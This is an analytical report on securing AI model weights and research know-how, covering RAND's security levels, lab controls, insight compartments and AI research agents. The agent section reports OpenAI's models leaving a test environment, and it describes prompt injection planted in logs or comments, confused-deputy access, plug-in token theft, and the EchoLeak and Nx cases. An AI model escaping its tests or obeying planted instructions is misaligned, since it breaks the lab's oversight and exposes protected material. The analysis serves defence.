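Confidential computing can limit what a cloud company's administrators can read. The processor encrypts a program's memory and releases the keys only to software that has passed a check. RAND recommended it for weights in 2024. It moves some of the trust from the administrators to the chip's designer.

Labs also have to move weights between sites. An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted transfer can record it and wait until someone breaks the encryption. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) discusses this method in connection with the NSA's December warning about cryptography. Changing the encryption later doesn't protect transfers already recorded. But weights lose value faster than many state secrets, so a recording that takes ten years to decrypt may contain only an obsolete model.

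Outside testers usually don't need a copy of the weights. Anthropic asks evaluators to connect the test environment only to the model's interface and to keep the interface's key outside that environment. The interface returns the model's answers, and the weights stay with Anthropic.

Companies have lost control of weights they shared with outsiders. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023 after Meta had sent it to approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version.

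### RAND's advice and the missing headcount

RAND's 2024 report recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, authorise fewer people to read them, and harden the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model. From level 2 of its security scale upward, weights should be stored only on servers, not on laptops or other personal devices.

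A hardened interface accepts only a few kinds of request, such as answering a question or training on a given dataset, and has no command that returns the weights. This lets a researcher work with a model every day without being able to copy its weights. Someone still has to maintain the interface, though, and administrators who can replace its software may be able to add such a command.

No leading developer has published how many people can read its weights, so outsiders can't easily judge whether a company has followed RAND's advice. "Fewer" could mean 20 people or 500, and the difference greatly affects the risk. The table gives the chance of a usable compromise within two years. It uses an invented rate, in which each authorised person has a 0.1% chance a year of working for a foreign service or losing control of their account.

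| People authorised | One person can copy the weights | Copying takes two compromised people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |

Requiring two people helps much more in the smaller group. With 500 people, an intelligence service has a fair chance of getting two of them over the period. The right-hand column is optimistic for both group sizes because it assumes an honest colleague always refuses an improper request.

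### What Anthropic's controls cover

Anthropic's 2025 report describes two controls that protect model weights. Employees who need access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Their permission then expires automatically. The company also began limiting how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary but expected them eventually to make it very difficult for even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems to remove a model before anyone noticed.

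Setting the limits had the side benefit of making Anthropic first find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company said it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection.

By February 2026, Anthropic had listed ten notable controls. One stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, which keeps employees from creating stray copies. Another rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen token should be useless on the intruder's own machine. Users of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. Anthropic describes the purpose of each control but publishes no test results.

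These protections are part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 standard, which is separate from RAND's level 3. The standard covers threats from criminals, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not from "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic distinguishes the two kinds of insider by access rather than skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider can do neither.

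An ordinary engineer who may request an hour of access to the weights therefore counts as sophisticated. The two-person rule applies to these employees and may well stop some of them, but Anthropic does not claim that its standard protects against them. Read literally, the definition could also include a cloud partner's technician who can log in to a server running the model. The wording doesn't settle whether Anthropic counts such technicians, but including them could greatly increase the number of people its standard doesn't claim to protect against.

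Removing all of an employee's access puts them in the group that the standard is supposed to stop. Replacing their standing access with temporary access does not put them in that group, but it reduces the time in which an intruder could use their account.

In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took about 150 product engineers off their usual work and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The company did not say how many accounts had this access before or after. It also set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some services that several systems had shared.

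Automated accounts matter because programs do nearly all the reads of the weights. A server that restarts overnight has to load the model without waiting for two people to approve it. The lab can instead tie the server's credential to that machine and to software the lab has checked. It still needs the limits on outgoing data in case an intruder takes over the machine. Research agents with access to the clusters add more automated accounts.

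### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI described a similar approach in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to the storage that held its research models' weights required approval from more than one person. Private network links connected that storage to the research environment, which could contact only approved internet destinations. The post is more than two years old, and OpenAI's systems have grown greatly since.

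Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. The September 2025 version recommended protection in line with RAND's level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. The framework presents these as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that one company's security achieves much less if its competitors don't match it. The recommendations don't show what level Google's own systems have reached.

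### Contractors who got a model but no weights

A case from April 2026 shows how much someone can do without a copy of the weights. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this access was available for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

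Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors got no weights or customer data, and nothing suggests that they tried to reach the weights. The case still illustrates why a boundary around the weights is worth having, because Anthropic could end the contractors' access by cancelling the key but could not have recalled a copied file.

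Many more people had legitimate access through the same platforms. About 50,000 workers vetted by outside vendors exchanged some 133 million messages and answers with Anthropic's models over eleven months. This is the closest thing to a published headcount, but it counts people who could use the models rather than read the weights.

A model's answers can also be worth stealing in bulk, because another developer can use them to train a weaker model, a technique called distillation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they really improve the copying model at high-risk tasks. The 50,000 workers averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a small group working together could have collected that many if each exchange counted as a transcript. However, distillation produces an imitation, which the thief still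 has to pay to train.

### The December 2026 ratings

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale for securing model weights. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

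Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, but the rating could be either too harsh or too generous, since an outside reviewer can miss both secret controls and exceptions to published ones. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as work still to do. Its August 2026 Risk Report again lists ten controls on weights, with caveats on six of them blacked out, and ai.rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six.

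Settling the dispute would not change the main finding much, because even level 3 isn't meant to stop a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's August report likewise says the company's protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet reliably stop them.

Rosen told the newspaper that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing staff access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much more and that the government should require them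 to.

Anthropic expects protecting the weights to get harder. In its August report, it notes that new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, which adds places where an intruder might find a copy. It also argues that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because they close off easier ways to obtain a model's capabilities.

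## How can a lab compartment know-how that lives in people, code and chat?

A lab can restrict access to its weights because they are files, and it can know which servers hold them. A training method is harder to restrict because it is spread across code, documents, chat and people's memories. Someone who steals the weights can also work out part of the method by studying the model.

RAND's plan, published by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues in July 2026, divides the know-how itself into compartments. Its insight security levels run from ISL1 to ISL5. Compartments begin at ISL2, where people observe them by custom. Higher levels enforce them with software, then with separate encryption keys, and finally with separate buildings.

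### Why insights resist centralising

A lab can keep its weights off laptops, but researchers have to read, change and discuss a training method to use it, so parts of the method end up on their machines and in their conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating such insights completely may be infeasible.

Labs also keep unintended copies of their insights, which can survive in email attachments, abandoned code branches, and drafts of conference talks and grant applications. A lab that locks its main repository still has to find all of these copies.

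How easy an insight is to protect depends on how long it takes to explain, how many people need it, what form it is in, and whether outsiders can detect it from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. A lab therefore can't rely on guarding only a few large secrets to protect its most valuable insights.

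This is why they make compartments the central principle. A lab that can't lock up every insight can still limit how many people and machines hold any complete insight, and it can stop an intruder in one research area from reading another area's work. Each lab has to choose its own boundaries, which might separate model architecture from data processing, research prototypes from production systems, or general methods from those that apply only to dangerous capabilities.

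The RAND team does not prescribe a specific control for each type of insight, because the same insight usually exists in several forms. A rule that protected only documents would not cover a method that its inventor can explain in conversation.

### How RAND built the ladder

In May 2025, RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with ten specialists, and ten more contributed separately. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. On worksheets, participants judged whether each method of attack was feasible and whether defences could stop it. RAND converted these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences. It used the gaps to find and adjust security levels that were too weak or too strong.

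The list covers 44 methods of attack in nine categories. RAND's 2024 report on weights had already described 38 of them. The six new ones are:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation without their noticing
- getting secrets from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets

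Most of these would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but they can capture an idea that fits in a few sentences. Looking at screens is also easy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which 91% of attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking succeeded. About half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible staff, former employees and tampered open-source software. They worried most about spying through people, which for them included employees revealing too much at conferences or social events.

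A recent criminal case suggests that hidden devices are a realistic concern. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October. Prosecutors charged him with concealing an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, no restriction on files would have stopped him from recording conversations there.

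The panel knew more about attacks than about AI research. Four participants were experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in spying through people, but only one in AI research. They were probably better at judging how an intruder would get in than how much of a training method a colleague needs to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the full feasibility scores are in an appendix, but they aren't there, so readers can't check how the experts rated each attack.

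### One question at every level

To show how the levels work, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow one question through an imaginary AI company. Its training team has a recipe that produces a model of a given ability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a separate team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so she can decide what to collect next. She doesn't need the rest of the recipe.

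At a company with no compartments and poor security, an employee asks a colleague about a method, and the colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. An intruder in her account, or in the account of anyone else in the channel, gets the method, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing costs. The company has no record of who copied it.

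ISL1 adds ordinary security, such as a second login factor and encrypted, logged messages. These measures may make it harder for an intruder to get in, but they don't reduce what he can take once he does. Dr. Chen, like any employee, can still open the training team's repository and read the full recipe. An intruder in her account can read it too, along with every other team's work.

#### ISL2: managers apply need-to-know

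At ISL2, only the training team and people with an explicit need can open the team's repository. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The head sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An intruder in her account gets the summary and her own team's material, but not the recipe.

This step reduces the intruder's reach the most. At every higher level, Dr. Chen still receives a summary, and the added measures make it harder for the intruder to get from her account to the recipe.

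ISL2 also costs little. Besides limiting who can open a repository, the lab trains staff to recognise spying, bans sending sensitive insights by text or personal email, and removes access promptly when people leave. But the system depends on managers willing to refuse colleagues. Hanssen got into FBI meetings because people were too polite to turn him away.

#### ISL3: codewords and automatic enforcement

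At ISL3, each compartment has a membership list, a codeword that reveals nothing about its subject, and its own nondisclosure agreement. The training team's compartment is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. The login system enforces the lists, so a helpful colleague can no longer simply let Dr. Chen into the repository.

An ALPINE researcher writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The summary goes through a logged channel, where a monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. Even an intruder who controls all of SUMMIT's systems, not just Dr. Chen's account, gets only the summary.

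Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the monitoring to expose an intruder who requests material from many compartments. A patient intruder could instead make occasional requests in Dr. Chen's name for things she might want. If each summary revealed a twentieth of the recipe, he could have all of it after 20 monthly requests. Each request might look harmless alone, so the lab should track how much it has told each compartment in total.

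ISL3 also includes measures against casual copying. The lab bans personal devices and USB drives for this work, restricts screenshots and copying text between programs, and requires people to clear their desks. It can also have its systems assemble the parts of a sensitive method only while a job is running, so that complete copies exist for less time.

#### ISL4: separate keys and tagged files

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two ALPINE members have to approve Dr. Chen's request, and the summary she gets carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy. Her computer's operating system kernel also tags every file she makes from the summary and blocks her from saving those files anywhere unapproved.

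An intruder with administrator control of every SUMMIT server still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that no single compromise opens several compartments. That holds only if the compartments don't share a login system, because an intruder who compromised it could open all of them. ISL4 calls for labs to reduce or eliminate shared systems, and the login system should be among the first they eliminate.

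Tags can follow copies of a file but not the ideas in it. Dr. Chen could remember the summary and type it out at home. Hidden marks can reveal whose copy leaked, and so can "canary traps", in which the lab gives people slightly different versions of a secret. Both work only if the lab sees the stolen copy, and it may never see one if a foreign government uses a training method quietly.

The lab also has to watch its staff more closely. Employees need approval to travel, are searched when they leave secure areas, and take compulsory holidays so that their stand-ins may notice something wrong. Those with the most sensitive access also disclose relationships that someone could use to pressure them. These measures may not expose an employee planted by a foreign service, but the compartments should limit that person to one area of research.

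#### ISL5: separate people, buildings and suppliers

At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT are in separate shielded buildings with no network connection between them, and their equipment comes from different suppliers. Nobody can belong to both, and researchers may have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving from one to the other. They may also have to work only on site, and possibly live there.

Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary and a security officer checks it. Staff then copy it to a portable drive and hand over the drive at a fixed place, always with two people present. An intruder in her account gets the same summary as before. To get the recipe, he needs a separate operation against ALPINE, such as recruiting someone who works there.

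Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an attacker now needs more resources as the number of compartments grows. But a security officer who checked the outgoing summaries of several compartments would have access across them, as Ames did at the CIA, so each compartment needs its own officer. The executives who allocate computing power among projects also need to know something about all of them, which would make them obvious targets.

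### What labs have done so far

OpenAI has used compartments for some projects. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI employees could access only projects they had specific clearance for, a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI is ramping up security*, people working on the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues admitted to the project. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection.

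A tent can't keep everything secret once a product is on sale. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite this concept as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek reportedly also learned from the answers of OpenAI's models, which a tent doesn't prevent either. The tent may still have given OpenAI a longer head start and kept some details secret.

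#### One repository for most of the code

The same company gave its staff much wider access to code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that it stored most of its code in a single repository, as AsiaOne reported in November 2026. Anyone who could open the repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting site GitHub and the chat service Slack. For that material, an intruder would have been in roughly the same position as at ISL1.

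OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. One of the five sources also said that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts are compatible, since a company can protect its best-known secrets and leave many smaller ones open. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much valuable research is still in the main repository, and a method may look minor until someone combines it with another.

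Companies use a single repository to make it easier to work across the whole codebase. But Plumb (2026) points out in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* that it doesn't isolate projects as separate repositories do. The Hacktron researchers showed how this can help an intruder when they got from a bug in OpenAI's public forum, through an employee's account, to the main repository in less than 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change and stopped, so they didn't find out how much they could have read.

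Hacktron wrote that it could in theory also have reached Slack messages and emails, because employees can connect these services to their accounts. Moving sensitive code into a restricted repository therefore achieves much less if the team keeps discussing it in an open chat channel.

#### Closed rooms and a closed building

Labs are also dividing their offices. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI uses "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

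A closed building makes it harder for other employees to overhear conversations, read whiteboards or plant a recorder. It does not protect against an intruder on the network or a spy who works in the building. Meta has not published how it divides the work inside, so the building could be one large compartment where everyone can learn about everything, like wartime Los Alamos.

Information can spread inside a company without anyone gaining physical access to a restricted area. In April 2026, Meta began collecting detailed data on how employees worked in order to improve its AI systems, but it paused the project after the data became visible across the company (TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026)). There is no indication that this exposed the research of Meta's Superintelligence Lab.

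These measures belong to different RAND security levels. Clearance for individual projects resembles ISL3, biometric locks appear at ISL4, and a closed building comes close to the ISL5 requirement. A repository that lets staff read sensitive projects unrelated to their work would not meet even ISL2, and an intruder who can't enter the building can read the same ideas in that repository. The levels are cumulative, so a lab with some measures from each isn't at the highest one.

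Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has also hired people from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that people had applied for jobs under false identities. Vetting will probably miss some of these applicants, which is a reason to limit what each new employee can read.

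### Will people carry the ideas out anyway?

An employee can give away an idea in one conversation or take it to a new job, which may make compartments seem pointless. AI companies hire from one another, and California, where many of them are based, generally doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Employees who leave still owe their old employer confidentiality, but it can be hard to prove where an idea came from, and they may not realise that something they learned at work is a trade secret.

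Compartments can't prevent this, but they reduce the number of people who could do it. Suppose 15% of a lab's staff leave each year, and one in 20 of those who leave tells a new employer about a particular method. These rates are invented. Over two years, a given employee then has about a 1.4% chance of passing the method on. The chance that at least one person does so is:

| People who know the method | Chance that a leaver passes it on within two years |
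|---|---|
| 300 | 98% |
| 30 | 34% |
| 10 | 13% |

If 300 people know the method, the lab should expect it to leak. If ten people know it, the lab will probably keep it secret for two years, which may be long enough, since some insights stop giving an advantage sooner. The calculation leaves out employees who talk while still employed, but a smaller group makes that less likely too.

A departing researcher can explain the idea behind a training method but probably can't recite tens of thousands of lines of code or hundreds of settings. The new employer would still have to work these out, though knowing that a method works saves it from trying many that don't. Employees who want to take more have to copy files. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a man who had left a technology firm to start his own company, accusing him of uploading the firm's confidential information while he worked there. Compartments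 and copying controls can limit this kind of theft much better than they can limit what people remember.

Another reply is that military units already keep such know-how secret well enough. Some have programmers who work for years on networks with no outside connection, learn valuable secrets, and later take civilian jobs without revealing them. On this view, AI researchers would do the same if they understood why it mattered, and secrecy wouldn't have to be perfect, because governments also accept some leaks.

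The comparison is encouraging but probably too favourable to the labs. People who reveal military secrets can go to prison, and their next employer usually has no use for details of a weapons system, whereas an AI researcher's next employer may be working on the same problem. Military secrecy has also failed badly, as Manning and Teixeira showed, and nobody can count the leaks that were never discovered. But Manning and Teixeira leaked documents they had copied from a computer network, so the experience of military units still supports the narrower claim that many people can be trusted not to repeat what they know. Labs could copy the way these units explain secrecy to new members.

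### Who combines the findings?

Dr. Chen's case is easy because she knows that the recipe exists and which fact she needs, and someone can give her that fact without revealing the recipe. Research often doesn't work like this. An ALPINE researcher who looked at Dr. Chen's data might see at once how to improve the recipe, but he won't ask for data he has never heard of. Szilard complained about this problem in the atomic bomb project.

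Summaries also work badly for short ideas. A summary can describe how a complicated recipe behaves and still leave out nearly all of its details. But if the whole insight is one sentence, such as "this kind of data makes training twice as efficient", any summary that helps Dr. Chen will help an intruder just as much, so the lab has to decide whether to tell her at all.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that banning people from belonging to several compartments is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often combine findings from different fields. They propose organising the work so that few people need access to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Grouping teams that often exchange results, as Los Alamos did, would help.

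A lab could also reserve the strictest levels for a few insights and leave most research at ISL2 or ISL3. The ladder allows this, since each lab decides which insights to protect and how strongly. But the lab has to recognise an important idea before it spreads. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, when few people expected it to become so valuable. By the time a lab realises an idea is valuable, hundreds of employees may know it, and moving the files into a new compartment won't make them forget it. New and unproven ideas therefore need at least the light protection of ISL2.

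Software can also breach a compartment even when employees follow its rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal AI assistant with access to all of a lab's code may show restricted material to employees who couldn't open it themselves.

### What has anyone tested?

No AI developer has published a test of the full set of levels. They rest on expert judgement, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them preliminary and warn against using them as a compliance checklist. RAND had the report peer-reviewed, which can catch errors in the reasoning but can't show whether a lab at ISL4 would keep its secrets from a foreign intelligence service.

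The experts strongly agreed that insights should be compartmentalized, but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Most participants from intelligence backgrounds thought these were essential against a foreign state, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The experts also disagreed about whether the higher levels justified the lost productivity.

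Intelligence agencies have tried some parts of the ladder. The FBI's New York office protected most of its sources from Hanssen by keeping files off a shared computer system, which supports the basic idea of ISL2. There is much less evidence on whether tagged files, monitored transfers and separate keys would work together in a lab where researchers exchange results every day.

A lab could test the boundary directly by giving a red team Dr. Chen's account for several months. The team would try to reconstruct a training method from another compartment, using whatever it found in code, chat, calendars and the summaries it managed to request. The lab could then train a small model with the reconstructed method and measure how much of the original method's saving in computing power it reproduced. If the team recovered 80% of the saving without opening the written recipe, restricting access to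 that file would not have protected the insight in it.

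## Do AI research agents undo the compartments?

An AI research agent weakens a lab's compartments if it can open more files than the person using it. Such an agent reads code, runs experiments and uses computing clusters on a developer's behalf. If one agent serves everyone and can open every project, an intruder who controls any account can ask it about all of them. If the agent can open only what its current user can open, the compartments mostly still work, though the agent gives an intruder some new ways to cross them.

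### Why labs give agents wide access

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why training became slower last week. The agent searches the repository for recent changes, reads the logs of several runs, launches short test jobs on the cluster and compares the results. The cause may be in code from a team she has never worked with. She can't list the necessary files beforehand, and every refused request interrupts the search, so the easiest arrangement is to let the agent read everything.

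Wide access also helps an agent combine findings from different projects, which is the work that compartments obstruct most. In the earlier example, sealing twelve projects off from one another blocked 92% of the ideas that required two findings, because nobody could see both. An agent that reads all twelve projects might find some of those blocked ideas, but an intruder would want the same access.

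Labs already use agents for much of their work. Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. An agent usually has to read code before changing it, so Claude probably reads much of the codebase too, though the figure doesn't measure how much of it any single agent can open. In August, Anthropic wrote that its use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for".

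An agent service that can read every project is another shared control system. In the earlier example with quarterly resets, the lab's expected loss was 93 of 288 units of material if intruders took over its identity provider at a rate of 2% a month and the lab didn't notice. If they also take over the agent service at the same rate, again unnoticed, the expected loss rises to about 130 units. This is almost as much as the 134 units the lab would expect to lose with a secure identity provider, no such agent service and no resets.

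### How an agent crosses a boundary

Norm Hardy described the basic problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. A computer company's compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to change that file asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The compiler did have permission, and it overwrote the billing records.

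An AI assistant with its own account can fail in the same way. Dr. Chen, the data researcher in RAND's example, can't open the training team's recipe. But if she asks a lab-wide assistant how the recipe works, the assistant requests the file through its own account, which has permission, and the file store releases it. An intruder in her account can therefore get the recipe by asking the assistant for it. He doesn't have to steal another password or move to another machine, so he avoids the actions that would normally expose him.

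Agents can also mix material from different compartments in their search indexes. To build an index, a program cuts the lab's documents into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model. If one index covers every compartment and doesn't record who may read each passage, the model can get passages that the person asking isn't allowed to read. An agent can also leak material through its memory if it saves notes from one team's task and loads them for another's.

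Training an internal model on the lab's documents mixes them even more thoroughly, because weights have no access lists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs at ISL2 and above to review any training on sensitive insights and keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary.

Prompt injection redirects an agent through instructions hidden in text it reads. A language model receives its user's request and any files as one stream of text, and it can treat words in a file as a command. At a lab, people in one compartment often write code comments, logs and results that agents in another compartment read. An intruder confined to Dr. Chen's compartment, SUMMIT, could plant instructions there and wait for an agent with access to the training team's compartment, ALPINE, to read them. The agent would then cross the boundary for the intruder under a legitimate identity.

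An intruder can also bypass the model and steal the agent's credentials, such as the token it uses to log in to the repository. Plug-ins, which connect an agent to services such as email or chat, may hold their own tokens. A flaw in a plug-in, or a malicious update from its outside developer, can give an intruder whatever access the lab gave the agent.

Agents can cross boundaries even without an intruder, as OpenAI's models did when they left a test environment in July 2026. Security specialists interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) said such tests may need a complete air gap.

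### Is an agent like a systems administrator?

The closest human equivalent to an AI research agent is a systems administrator, since both may need access across compartments. Snowden was an administrator, and his rights let him copy files he was only supposed to maintain. But a lab can vet an administrator, and an administrator who gets a strange request may refuse or ask a colleague about it. Nobody can bribe or blackmail an agent, but a stranger may be able to redirect it with a few sentences in a file that it reads.

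A trick that works on one agent may also work on many, because a lab may run thousands of copies of one model, while two human administrators rarely make the same mistake on the same day. Agents also read much faster than people. AsiaOne reported that the complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

A lab can control an agent more tightly than a human administrator. It can start the agent on each task with a blank memory, give it access to only two folders and revoke that access an hour later. An administrator would struggle to work under such rules and might resign. But the lab still needs people to maintain the agent service, and anyone who can change an agent's instructions or copy its credentials has the same access as the agent.

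### What AI tools reached in real cases

The OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 over a hidden recorder also allegedly used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to identify the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to a court filing reported by AsiaOne. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The case was still before the court in early December (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

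It isn't public whether the engineer could have opened those documents himself. If he could, the tool only saved him time, as the FBI's search system did for Hanssen. If he couldn't, the tool was a confused deputy. Either way, he probably had no need to know about the meetings, so a lab should also check whether its ordinary permissions are too broad before it connects an agent to its documents.

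OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that the arrested employee had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). OpenAI's statement didn't cover executives' travel plans, which can help a spy decide whom to record and when.

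In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular package of tools for building software, which stayed online for about five hours. Once installed, the malicious code used any AI coding assistants it found on the developer's machine to look for files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it collected in public repositories. The security company Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the stolen data, and attackers later used such tokens to make thousands of private repositories public.

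The assistants could open only what the malicious code could already open, because both ran under the developer's account. They mainly saved the attackers some of the work of coding a search, and some refused to help. If a lab had also connected an assistant to its shared repositories and chat, the assistant could have given the attackers much more.

An AI assistant can leak data to outsiders even when it has only its user's permissions. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's email and documents. An outsider could email an employee and get Copilot to leak information from other messages and files the employee could open, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The flaw could have exposed everything Copilot could retrieve for one person,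 which could include several projects if that person was an executive.

In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed another fault, in which Copilot summarised emails that companies had labelled confidential, although their policies should have prevented this. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. If a lab used similar labels to keep restricted files away from an agent, the same kind of fault could cause a more serious leak, because the agent might serve people who weren't allowed to read those files.

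### Permissions that follow the user

A lab can prevent the confused deputy problem by limiting the agent to its user's permissions. When Dr. Chen starts a task, the login system issues a token that names both her and the agent. The file store opens a file only if both have permission, so the agent can't read anything she couldn't. Hardy favoured a similar solution, in which users give a program the permission to use a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then have written the user's output with the user's authority instead of its own.

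The rule gets harder to apply when several people or agents are involved. An agent that answers in a chat channel with 30 members should use only the permissions that all 30 share, or it may tell everyone what only one member is allowed to know. If it passes part of a task to another agent, it has to include the user's name in the request, because the other agent might otherwise use its own, broader account. Jobs that run without a user need an identity tied to one project. An executive who can open everything will have an agent that can too, unless the executive uses a narrower account for routine work.

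Issuing a separate credential for each task can narrow an agent's access further. An agent working in two folders would get a credential for only those folders, and it would expire when the task ends. People would find it tiresome to request access twenty times a day, but software can do it automatically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already call for administrators at ISL3 to use short-lived credentials tied to a specific justification. For agents, as for people, limiting which files a credential opens helps more than limiting how long it lasts. People couldn't review thousands of requests a day, so a program would have to approve most of them, and that program would become a shared control system.

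A separate index for each compartment keeps searches apart. Filtering one large index by the user's permissions is cheaper, but a single error in the filter could expose every compartment. In either design, the system has to check the user's permissions before any text reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is unreliable, because a persistent user may find a way to extract it. The lab also has to separate the agents' memories and, when someone leaves a compartment, remove the notes their agent saved there.

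### Tracking where information came from

Permissions control what an agent can open but not what it does with the contents, which is why EchoLeak was possible. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts on the data or sends it anywhere.

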